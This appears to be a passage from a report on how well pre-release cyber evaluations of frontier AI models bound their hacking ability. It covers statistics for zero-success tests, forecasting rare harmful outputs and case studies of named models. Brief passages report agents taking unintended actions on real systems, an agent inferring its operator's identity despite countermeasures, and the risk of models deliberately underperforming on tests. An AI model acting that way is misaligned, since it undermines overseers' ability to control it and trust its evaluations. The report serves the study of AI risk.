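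New methods can make an old margin obsolete. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later used the same unit for reasoning training, expressing the gain as the extra compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. A margin based on the 2023 survey would not have included reasoning training. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict gains from future techniques, but described their draft as incomplete and partly guesswork.

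Barnett and Thiergart have a more basic objection to safety buffers. A buffer gives a warning only if milder abilities appear well before dangerous ones, but one improvement in elicitation could bring out both at the same time.

### What a fixed attacker budget can buy

An attacker's budget in dollars is easier to test than a multiplier on training compute, because evaluators can spend the same amount themselves. In the study by Wei and colleagues, eight hours on one high-end chip cost less than $36. The original agent solved an average of 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. The best method within that budget improved on this by more than 40% in relative terms, which works out to at least 81% of the tasks.

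The comparison favors the attacker, since the improved result allowed repeated attempts and the baseline did not. Part of the increase is the difference between an average attempt and the best of several. Wei and colleagues also found that the largest gains came where an attacker could restart after a failure, which is not always possible against a live system.

The study gives another lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with $36, although it defines its attacker clearly. The simulated attacker had no help from people or stronger models. A real one could give the agent a web browser or study its failures by hand, and might do better for the same money.

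Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and turns until performance stops improving, and publish evidence that it has stopped. Only one of the seven earlier evaluations they compared had varied both. This would at least ensure that testers don't stop sooner than an attacker with the same scaffold and a larger budget would.

### What zero successes can establish

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

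upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten failures the limit is 26%, and it falls slowly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

Low success rates matter because attackers can also try repeatedly. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten runs of a test about 60% of the time. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts with the same model would succeed at least once with probability

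1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The two calculations together show how many runs an evaluator needs. After n failures, the highest plausible chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in m attempts is

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

Suppose all of an evaluator's runs fail, and an attacker then makes the same number of attempts. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%. To bring that limit below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker has attempts. For an attacker with 20 attempts, that means nearly 1,170 failures in a row. AISI paid an average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, the evaluator would spend about $11,700 on a single task, and the attacker would spend $200.

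The requirement is much lower when an attacker gets only one chance, perhaps because a failure would alert the defenders. In that case, 59 failures are enough to put the attacker's chance of success below 5%.

These numbers apply to repeated runs of one task. An evaluator who tries many tasks once each can estimate the average success rate on similar tasks, if the tasks are a random sample. With 40 tasks and the split that NAAIMES recommends, only eight to 12 would remain for the final score. If the agent failed all of them, its average success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 31% with eight tasks or 22% with 12. These limits apply only to the average, so the agent might still solve one particular task every time.

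The formula also assumes that the attacker repeats the evaluator's setup without learning. Wei and colleagues found that an agent did better when it could revise its instructions after each failure than when it only tried again. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would therefore have a better chance than the formula predicts.

A different scaffold can make the limit irrelevant. In Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo did not fully solve any buffer-overflow task in 20 plain attempts, which gives an upper limit of 14% on its success rate per attempt for each task. But the same model scored 0.71 on its first attempt in the scaffold. The limit was correct for plain attempts, and more of them would have lowered it without making it apply to attempts with a scaffold.

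### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failed run gives only a yes-or-no result, even if the model came close to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each trial by estimating the probability that a model would give a harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so researchers can often calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

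Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow in a predictable way as the number of queries increases. They converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of queries.

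As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 gets one time in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 should get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have recorded no harmful answers.

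Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time.

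A tenfold error could change a safety decision, even though accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for such a long extrapolation. If an attacker makes 20 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a rate of 5% gives 64%.

The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. Like the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, they predict what more of the same testing would find, so they don't cover an attacker who invents a new type of query.

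A hacking agent's overall chance of success is much harder to calculate than the probability of one short answer, because the agent can take hundreds of steps and there may be many ways to succeed. Evaluators could estimate that chance by running the agent many times, but the method was supposed to avoid those repeated runs.

### Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, since a different setup might still succeed. They add that a model which narrowly fails every part of an attack might learn what it is missing while working on the task, so those failures would not rule out its completing the whole attack.

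Running the same setup more times cannot answer this objection. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate how further runs of a setup would go because those runs are like the ones already tested. But untried setups are not a random sample of anything, and the best of them may not exist yet.

The usual reply is that a safety decision doesn't require proof that an ability is absent under all conditions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a tight token limit, which undermines a test that claims to measure an agent's general hacking ability. If the claim is only about one model with a particular scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what the test measures, and the remaining question is whether the result applies to real use.

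An upper limit can be conditional in the same way. A developer might claim that a small criminal group, with $10,000 and the scaffolds now available to the public, is unlikely to complete a certain kind of attack with this model in the next six months. Each part of the claim makes it easier to test:

- Naming the attacker lets the evaluator assemble testers with more time and skill than that group has.
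- Naming the budget shows how many tokens and attempts the test must cover.
- Naming the period limits how much scaffolds can improve before the next test.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can in principle set such limits for misuse. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are also hard to assess because much of the information is secret. They considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability.

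They also suggested that skilled attackers might not put much effort into eliciting capabilities from models that were no better than people, unless the models saved them a lot of work. That is less reassuring now that agents can cheaply search large programs for unknown flaws, so evaluators in 2026 should probably assume that skilled attackers will make the effort.

A conditional limit is therefore most credible when the attacker is an amateur, the period is short and the developer controls access to the model. The testers still have to judge whether the attacker might think of a method they missed, but they can check that judgement by asking another team to beat their result. If the limit no longer holds, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

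Publishing the weights removes most of these advantages, because the attacker could then be anyone, including a state, and the period the limit must cover has no end. No published method can support an upper limit under those conditions.

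## How testing before release has compared with later results

In 2024, Meta concluded from test scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking soon. Within two months, Glazunov and Brand overturned those scores, mainly by giving the same models a scaffold. Few comparisons since then have isolated the effect of elicitation as clearly. When a model does better in a second test, the testers may have improved elicitation by allowing more tokens or building a better scaffold. But they may also have tested a newer version of the model or written a different test.

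### Mythos Preview before and after a new checkpoint

AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI says no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

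Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in three of ten. The improvement is not purely an effect of elicitation, because the model itself had changed, although both sets of results carry the name Mythos Preview. It therefore does not show that the first test missed half of what the model could do. AISI also notes that later versions of one model can change estimates of what leading AI can do without any new release.

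Ten attempts per checkpoint are also too few to measure the change well. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and solved The Last Ones nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance alone would split those successes six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. But the new success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation, as does Epoch AI's description of an early version much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

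Even so, the April test probably left some ability hidden. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached the cap. To find out how much of the later improvement was latent in the first checkpoint, AISI would have to rerun it with a larger token budget or a better scaffold. The extra training could also have brought out existing ability, as fine-tuning sometimes does.

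AISI's results for GPT-5.5 include a smaller but clearer example. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of the six longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the cap. AISI doesn't mention any change to the model or the task, so the larger token budget probably explains the difference.

Other differences between reports are small enough that they may not reflect a difference in ability. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI's later post reports three. The same article gives Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks as 68.6%, not 73%.

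Some large differences in scores also come from comparing different models rather than from elicitation. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed such gains particularly to models' ability to work for longer on their own. A better scaffold or a larger budget might have closed part of the 49-point gap, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

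### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra around its release in September 2026. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On 1 December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's most hardened simulated network, in every run that finished.

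AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. These are the results, with the times and costs that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, took from AISI:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
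| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. The time of 5 hours 18 minutes and cost of $50 that many headlines gave for GPT-6.2 Astra are from its single best run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate on this range above roughly 78%, at 95% confidence.

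The conditions of the test affect how far the result carries over to a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold.
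- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

The first three conditions made success easier than it would be for an outsider attacking a guarded company with the public model. The lack of internet access probably made success harder. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately, which would show how much the setup error mattered.

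Irregular and AISI used different targets, and Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than a network without active defenders. AISI's later result therefore does not refute Irregular's or show that Irregular elicited too little. But anyone who read the September result as a general limit on what the model could do to a well-secured network would have been wrong within about three months.

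The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are more relevant to latent ability because, according to Thesis9, AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. OpenAI had released Sol in July, so if somebody now gets it through Zero Energy with a better scaffold, the improvement will be due to elicitation. Until then, the difference between Sol and the Astra models is best read as a difference between the models themselves, though more elicitation would have removed an unknown share of it.

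### Kimi K3 and models that anyone can download

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and the American testing centre CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, in time for people to read it before the planned release. The results, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed the model well behind the leaders:

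| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete solutions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Exploits that gave full control, given a known browser flaw | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their usual cyber tests. The estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which contains the 41 browser flaws. If those are a fair sample of similar flaws, 41 failures put the model's average rate of complete success in that setup below about 7%.

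One success in ten attempts on The Last Ones is harder to dismiss. The true success rate could be less than 1% or more than 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker with a similar target would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A later scaffold that doubled the odds of success would raise the rate to 18% and cut the number of attempts to 12.

Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, so it could not withdraw the model in response to such a scaffold. TechInformed notes that outside companies can now run the model on their own infrastructure. They can also fine-tune it, and no developer sees what they ask it to do. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

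The July scores are therefore a starting point for an open model, and better elicitation can only raise them. They may already have been a little low. The Decoder reports that AISI had not tuned its setup for other open models it tested, and AISI said those results might slightly underestimate the models' best performance. Evaluators could retest Kimi K3 whenever a much better public scaffold appears, and warn defenders if the score rises.

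### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with Californian law and the EU's code of practice, treats any one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. The company says it applies "appropriate" safety margins but does not specify their size. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out.

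The same document says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with calling a single result a lower bound, unless OpenAI has some estimate of the elicitation gap. More promisingly, the framework requires OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting a risk. A major improvement in public scaffolds would be an obvious condition to list.

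Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's abilities. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI must either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If testing underestimates a model's abilities, the model could therefore face much weaker rules.

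The Astra models show how a precautionary rating can help. In August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI said its early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Irregular's test then found no success against fully hardened targets, which alone might have suggested a lower rating. AISI's December results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. A company that waited for a complete demonstration would not have applied stricter rules until after GPT-6 Astra's release.

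Full elicitation is a common aim across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities. Neither this intention nor Google DeepMind's standard of what a motivated bad actor would do commits a company to a particular number of tokens, attempts or weeks of scaffold work.

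The EU code calls for elicitation matched to likely misusers and expected use, and for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. Two companies could give testers very different amounts of time and both claim to comply.

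Testers and developers differ in how much they disclose about the conditions behind a score. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI gave the number of runs and the token cap for every model it compared. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o had ten runs of up to 10 million tokens, while Mythos Preview had ten of up to 100 million. Companies tend to put a single figure first in their announcements. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with "a 100% score" on ExploitBench, and readers can't tell from that figure alone how many tokens or attempts each success took.

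System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, also cover information that capability scores leave out. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The card for the GPT-6.2 models reports their Critical rating and says that only approved security users can use the more permissive version. These details matter for judging what the public can do with a model, but estimating the elicitation gap also requires knowing the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools and how much work went into the scaffold.

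### Short access and exhausted tests

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its launch. Twelve runs of median length would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI presumably ran several at once. Parallel runs give testers more attempts but not more rounds of improving the scaffold, because in each round someone has to wait for a run to fail, work out why, make a change and try again. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, four days would allow about two such rounds. A tester who stopped every run after 42 hours would have missed roughly half of that model's successes.

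AISI spent two weeks working on a hacking scaffold, and a project like that would not fit into such a short period. Testers can do much of the work in advance on older models, but they can't know which parts will suit the new one.

AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for access to models, since it has no legal power to make them share one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators commonly have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. A tester with a few days and no power to demand more is poorly placed to establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

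Better planning can save some testing time. A tool described in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where estimates are precise enough. This could free up runs for the hardest tasks, but it can't show how results would change with a different scaffold.

Tests can also become too easy almost at once. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can now use the range to measure whether a better setup makes those models faster or cheaper, but not whether it makes them more likely to succeed. ExploitBench became too easy almost as quickly. In July the most capable models achieved full control on about half of its flaws, and by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score.

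### Containment and realism

Until the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access to the open internet in some cyber tests, because an attacker would have it. Several organisations, including AISI, then reported that agents under test had taken actions on real systems that their operators had not intended. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work at the end of September, it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

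These precautions are necessary, but they can widen the elicitation gap. An agent without the internet can't download a standard tool or look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, and that kind of help made a big difference in ClawsBench. Monitors that stop suspicious runs could also end some attempts that would have succeeded. But containment also makes it harder for agents to cheat.

Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range without internet access, so the lack of access can't have hidden their ability to succeed, though it may have slowed them down. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and nobody can tell from these runs whether it would have with internet access. Containment is therefore most likely to distort results for models that are close to succeeding, and safety decisions are hardest for those models.

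Evaluators could restore some realism by giving agents an offline copy of ordinary documentation and software, which they would have to keep up to date and free of solutions. Even then, an agent may recognise an isolated network as a test. In an experiment that AISI reported in April 2026, an agent confined to AISI's research platform worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. A model that can do this might also recognise a dangerous-capability test and deliberately underperform.

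### When real use matched the tests, or fell short of them

Some results from real systems agree with the high test scores. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to look for setup mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that the models can find real faults, but weak evidence about an outsider's chances, because the models had the owners' help.

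Scores on known flaws can be a poor guide to performance on new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may simply be harder. In either case, using the first score to predict success on recent flaws would have overestimated it by a factor of about two and a half. The 39.0% is a lower bound on what the model could do with those flaws in a better setup, so it could underestimate success in real use.

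The ranges probably overstate what the models would achieve against a company with a working security team. After testing Mythos Preview on its undefended ranges, AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of trying leading models in its own cyber defence, also warns that artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance. Testing attacks on ranges with active defenders would reduce that uncertainty. AISI has said since April that it intends to build ranges with live monitoring and incident response. Zero Energy only partly met that aim, because it had automated controls but nobody monitoring it.
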